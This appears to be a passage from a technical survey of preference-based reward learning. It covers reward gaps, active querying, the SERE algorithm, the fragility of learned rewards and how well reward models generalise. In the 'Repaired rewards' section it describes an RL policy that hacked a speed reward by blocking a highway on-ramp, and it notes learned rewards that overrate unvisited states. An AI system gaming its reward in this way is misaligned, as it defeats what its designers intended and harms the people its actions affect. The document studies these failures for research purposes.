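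These wide margins don't reflect how much better people find the best responses. Suppose the chatbot gives W, X, Y and Z equally often, and the developer pairs the best of N responses with a fresh random one. The formula of Pukdee and colleagues then gives the following reward gaps:

| Pair | Learned gap, N = 2 | Learned gap, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X and W | 1.10 | 2.71 |
| Y and X | 0.51 | 1.47 |
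| Z and Y | 0.34 | 0.99 |

This table depends only on the order of the true rewards. The learned reward ranks all four responses correctly, but it doesn't reproduce the preference probabilities of a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model.

### Can people answer close questions?

A question can be easy for the person to answer even when the learner can't predict the answer. The standard online method chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, called information gain. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to Z being 3 better or 3 worse than Y. It can't predict the answer, but the person will answer correctly 95% of the time, so a single answer provides about 0.72 bits of information out of a possible 1. If the difference were 0.1 instead of 3, an answer would provide only about 0.002 bits. Early on, the learner should therefore ask about large differences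 whose direction is uncertain. Close comparisons become useful later, when it needs to measure the gaps precisely.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use information gain to choose questions and also tell people what to look at. In their user study, 12 people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot started with a good estimate of most of the reward but had little information about one feature, such as the distance to the laptop. In some conditions, it named that feature and asked people to focus on it.

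After ten queries per task, the robot recovered the reward better when it gave this explanation. It also did better when it started out uncertain about the neglected feature instead of relying on misleading demonstrations, and the two changes worked best together. People found the questions easier to answer with an explanation. The researchers told participants which objectives to pursue, so the study measured how well people could communicate a given reward. It didn't vary how close the options were in value.

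In simulations, explanations that focused on one feature helped at first but could hold back learning later, because answers about the distance to the laptop alone don't show how to weigh it against keeping the cup upright. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

There is little direct evidence about close comparisons. *ReFigBench* (2026) reports human judgments of AI-made copies of scientific figures. Two people judging the same pair agreed only 59.1% of the time, and an automated judge disagreed with people mostly on the closest pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two people with the same rewards would agree 50% of the time when the options have equal reward, 61% when the rewards differ by 1, and 91% when they differ by 3. A rate of 59.1% is therefore plausible for fairly close pairs. But people with different tastes would also disagree, and frequent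 ties in the human judgments make the comparison with the model less exact.

Different tastes are a particular problem for a learner that combines many people's answers. Suppose half of them prefer Z to Y by 3 and the other half prefer Y to Z by 3. The combined answers split evenly, so the learner concludes that Y and Z are equally good, which is wrong for everyone. The even split also maximises p(1 − p), so an algorithm that looks for near-ties would favour this query. To tell real indifference from disagreement, the learner has to ask the same person the same question more than once.

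People may also call a pair a tie instead of choosing. In a study of expert judgments of visual quality, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's overall ranking, which suggests that they missed real differences. If a learner's queries mostly compare similar options, the answers will depend more on how readily each annotator declares a tie.

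## What do experiments show?

Drago and colleagues tested SERE, their algorithm for finding a compatible reward, on randomly generated problems with simulated answers. Its rewards led to good policies. But the tests didn't include a comparison with the rewards that policy optimisation produces, so evidence on how the two compare has to come from other researchers, who were mostly studying other questions.

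### SERE in random environments

Each problem had five stages, with three, five or seven states and the same number of actions, which gives 9, 25 or 49 state-action pairs. Drago and colleagues chose the dynamics at random and drew the rewards uniformly between 0 and R_max, which was 1, 3 or 5. They averaged every result over five problems.

The first experiment varied ε, the error that SERE allows in the reward, and measured the true expected return of the best policy for each learned reward. The table shows the results for three states and three actions.

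| Allowed error ε | R_max = 1 | R_max = 3 | R_max = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 1 | 3.576 | 10.727 | 17.878 |
| 2.5 | 3.575 | 10.727 | 17.878 |
| 5 | 3.573 | 10.726 | 17.857 |
| 7.5 | 3.572 | 10.723 | 17.847 |
| Best policy | 3.576 | 10.727 | 17.878 |

With five states and five actions, the learned policy matched the best one to three decimal places at every ε. (The best returns in the three columns are almost exactly in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5, so the columns probably show the same five problems with rescaled rewards, not 15 different ones.)

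The losses are far smaller than the guarantee requires. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, even a completely wrong reward is within 7.5 of the true one. Yet the policy lost only 0.004, whereas choosing actions at random would have returned about 2.5 instead of 3.576.

Drago and colleagues attribute this to their worst-case analysis, which makes SERE collect many more answers than it needs. If we leave out constants and set δ to 0.05 and the index to 1/4, an ε of 7.5 still requires about 620 answers per query with 9 state-action pairs and 13,300 with 25. The standard error of each gap is then about 0.08 in the smaller problem and 0.02 in the larger one, which probably explains why the larger one showed no loss. SERE always had plenty of answers in this experiment, so the results don't show how few it needs.

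The second experiment varied λ, the tolerance in SERE's search for a good chain. In each round of this search, the learner asks every remaining query once. The next table gives the average number of rounds for three states and three actions.

| λ | R_max = 1 | R_max = 3 | R_max = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,300 | 38,300 | 191,250 |
| 0.3 | 960 | 4,928 | 31,088 |
| 0.5 | 590 | 2,120 | 12,870 |
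| 1 | 342 | 900 | 4,560 |

The search starts with 36 queries at each stage and always keeps at least eight, so 342 rounds require between 2,700 and 12,300 answers per stage, and 191,250 rounds require between 1.5 and 6.9 million. The largest average is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 234,407, so one or two difficult problems may account for most of it.

The additional rounds hardly improved the chain. At R_max = 5, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 took 42 times as many rounds but raised the average index by at most 0.002 at any stage. A longer search gives a more precise estimate of the index, so SERE needs fewer answers when it measures the gaps afterwards. The published results don't include the total number of answers, so it's unclear which λ needs the fewest overall.

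Larger problems needed fewer rounds, because more rewards in the same range lie closer together. With seven states and seven actions, R_max = 5 and λ = 1, the search took 474 rounds, compared with 4,560 for the smallest problem. But each stage of the larger problem starts with 1,176 queries, so 474 rounds can take up to 557,000 answers per stage, while the smallest problem can take up to 164,000.

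Drago and colleagues tested each policy in the same environment they had computed it for. They didn't change the environment, run a policy optimisation method for comparison or collect human answers. Their simulations therefore don't test the advantage they claim for compatible rewards.

### Training new policies on an old reward

A learned reward should at least be good enough to train another policy in the same environment. Researchers can check this by freezing the reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a compatible reward would pass this test, but a reward that is accurate only in the states the original policy visited could fail.

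McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran this test on a method close to that of Christiano and colleagues. Papers on reward learning usually report only the performance of the original policy, which trains while the reward is still changing.

McKinney and colleagues' main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward and loses some for the effort. A program answered 2,000 queries about 50-step clips according to the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers kept the number of queries fixed but varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of queries. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward.

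With a larger budget, the original policy earned a higher true return, but the new policies earned a lower one. Looking only at the original policy would have suggested that the longest training worked best.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that longer training makes the data too narrow. A policy that trains longer between rounds becomes good early, so most of its clips show good running. In an example run with 8 million steps, the clips were concentrated at high rewards, while in one with 1 million steps they covered a much wider range. A new policy starts with random movements, and a reward learned mostly from good running may give it little guidance on how to improve.

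This explanation fits the theory, since answers about good running don't determine the reward for anything else. It is a hypothesis, because McKinney and colleagues didn't test it directly. One direct test would be to add clips of poor running to the narrow data and see whether the new policies recovered.

The original policies show that a learner can do well at policy optimisation without finding a reusable reward. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter if the user only needs a policy for that environment. But they argue that such a method learns a policy and shouldn't be described as learning a reward function.

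#### High rewards in unfamiliar places

A simpler experiment shows how a learned reward can mislead a new policy. In the "stay inside" environment, a wall with a narrow doorway divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside and an outside, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policy rarely left, so the queries contained little information about the squares outside. The neural network still assigned rewards to those squares, sometimes higher than any it assigned inside.

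McKinney and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times. When the reward came from a single network, some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original one.

Each of the five networks learned from a different random resample of the answers, so they tended to make different mistakes about the outside. Suppose the inside is worth 10, and one network wrongly gives an outside square 20 while the other four give it 0. The average is 4, so the new policy stays inside. But averaging doesn't add information about the outside, and it wouldn't help if all five networks made the same mistake.

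The original policies performed about equally well with one network or five. Again, only the new policies revealed the difference.

In a smaller 10-by-10 grid, where the agent had to reach a corner, the effect of the training budget didn't appear. The new policies did slightly better than the original ones, and longer training didn't make them worse. After about 400,000 steps, the learned reward started to move away from the true one, on a measure that ignores scale and potential shaping, but this didn't harm the policies.

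McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple environment, the original policy either finds the best route or explores so little that learning fails completely. The way they obtained the new policies may also matter. In the grids, they directly calculated a near-optimal policy for the learned reward, whereas the running robot had to improve gradually from poor early behaviour. The theory of Drago and colleagues also covers environments with a limited number of states and actions, where this problem may be less common.

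#### Repaired rewards

More recent results are better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a human-written reward function and uses preferences to learn a correction. In a traffic simulation, for example, the written reward was the cars' average speed. The policy trained on it used self-driving cars to block a highway on-ramp so that no other cars could join and slow traffic.

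In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the corrected reward and compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. If the written reward ranks two trajectories in the wrong order, the algorithm tends to lower the reward of the worse one rather than raise the reward of the better one. This makes the correction less likely to overrate behaviour that nobody has compared.

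Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies on the repaired rewards in simulations of highway traffic, pandemic lockdown rules, and insulin treatment for diabetes. Averaged over three runs, the new policies performed almost as well as possible in every simulation.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained the new policies for longer than the algorithm had trained its own policies during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but eventually got worse in the insulin simulation. They therefore recommend training a new policy for as many steps as the algorithm used during the repair.

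A compatible reward would make this limit unnecessary, because further improving the learned reward would also improve the true one. The decline suggests that the repaired insulin reward still overrated some treatments, which the policy reached only after a longer search.

The successes don't show that rewards learned entirely from preferences are equally reliable. The written reward already gives reasonable values to much of the behaviour that no query covers, so the algorithm has less to learn. A program also generated all the preferences from the true reward.

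### Using a reward in a new environment

Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) came closest to testing whether a learned reward still works when the environment changes. They studied delivery robots in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*.

In the first task, a robot learns a person's preferences for routes over brick, gravel, sand and grass. It learns from one map of 15 by 15 squares and then plans routes on three others. In the second task, the robot learns how to weigh distance, travel time and changes in elevation on an invented network of nine junctions and 12 streets. It then uses those weights on a real street map.

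Their method, CRED, draws several sets of weights from the robot's current beliefs and computes the best policy for each. It then chooses the pair of resulting routes for which the person's answer is expected to be most informative. It also looks for changes to the map, such as replacing grass with gravel, that would make the answer more informative. The person can therefore judge routes on maps that don't exist, which is close to Drago and colleagues' assumption that the learner can show people any trajectory.

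The table shows the average percentage of true reward that the robot lost in the new environments, for ten simulated users. The "average weights" method takes its trajectories from the best policy for the robot's average estimate, with a quarter of the actions chosen at random.

| Source of the routes | New terrain maps | Real streets |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.70% | 0.01% |
| Several sets of weights, original map | 4.54% | 1.72% |
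| Average weights, changed maps | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Average weights, original map | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Random movement, original map | 4.43% | 0.33% |

On the new terrain maps, the robot that took its routes from the average weights on the original map lost nine times as much reward as the robot that used CRED. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing the two goals, because the first robot's method mostly shows people the routes that are best by its current estimate. But that method still learns a reward rather than aiming only for a good policy.

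The rest of the table is less clear. When the robot used average weights, changing the map reduced its loss on the terrain maps from 6.32% to 4.77% but raised it on real streets from 0.62% to 3.49%. Random movement did better on the streets than any method except CRED. Tung and colleagues found that CRED was statistically significantly better than all the other methods only on the terrain maps.

Transfer is also easier here than in general because Tung and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with the same weights everywhere. The robot only has to learn a few weights rather than a separate reward for each of 225 squares, and it can learn something about how the person compares grass with gravel from any map that has both. This may be why the loss was only about 6% even in the worst result.

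### Reward models for chatbots

A chatbot's reward model faces a similar change when users ask about a new subject or when developers use it to train a different language model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that current reward models often fail outside their training data because that data isn't varied enough.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives detailed figures for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers turned each into an ordinary reward model, which scores responses directly, and separately trained it with DPO to obtain an implicit reward. They trained on preferences about either general chat or mathematics, then measured how often each reward ranked a pair of responses correctly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

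| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

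After training on mathematics, both kinds of reward ranked about 97% of new mathematics examples correctly, but they were hardly better than guessing on chat and code. Their accuracy on mathematics did not predict their accuracy on the other two.

The implicit reward was also sensitive to changes in wording. In a controlled test with four smaller models, the researchers trained each reward to score responses that agreed with a statement higher than responses that disagreed. They then reworded the responses without changing their meaning. The ordinary reward models ranked all the new pairs correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked about 2% correctly.

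The paper traces this to how training changes the two rewards. An ordinary reward model scores the language model's internal representation of a response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. DPO instead changes the probabilities of particular words. Raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of another, so the implicit reward may favour a reworded disagreement. But after training on chat, the implicit reward did better than the ordinary one on mathematics and code, so neither kind is always more reliable.

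These figures measure how well the rewards rank existing responses. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also used 17 reward models to train the same language model by reinforcement learning. The language model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before this training. A version trained with DPO scored 60.3, and most of the reasonably good reward models brought the language model to about the same level.

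The results were much worse when the reward model was built from a different language model or trained on different prompts than the policy. In these cases, some reward models with top scores on the benchmark did little or nothing to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the method used to build a good reward model to their own language model, instead of reusing the finished reward model.

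Benchmark scores were more informative when the reward model was only used to choose the best of 16 existing responses. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. One likely reason is that 16 ordinary responses rarely include one with a reward that is far too high, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy to increase the reward.

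As the policy changes, its responses become less like the ones people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the original responses may not lead to the best policy.

Drago and colleagues expect a learned reward to work for a new agent, but these reward models often don't. SERE is not a practical replacement because it treats every possible response as a separate action and has to include each one in at least one query.
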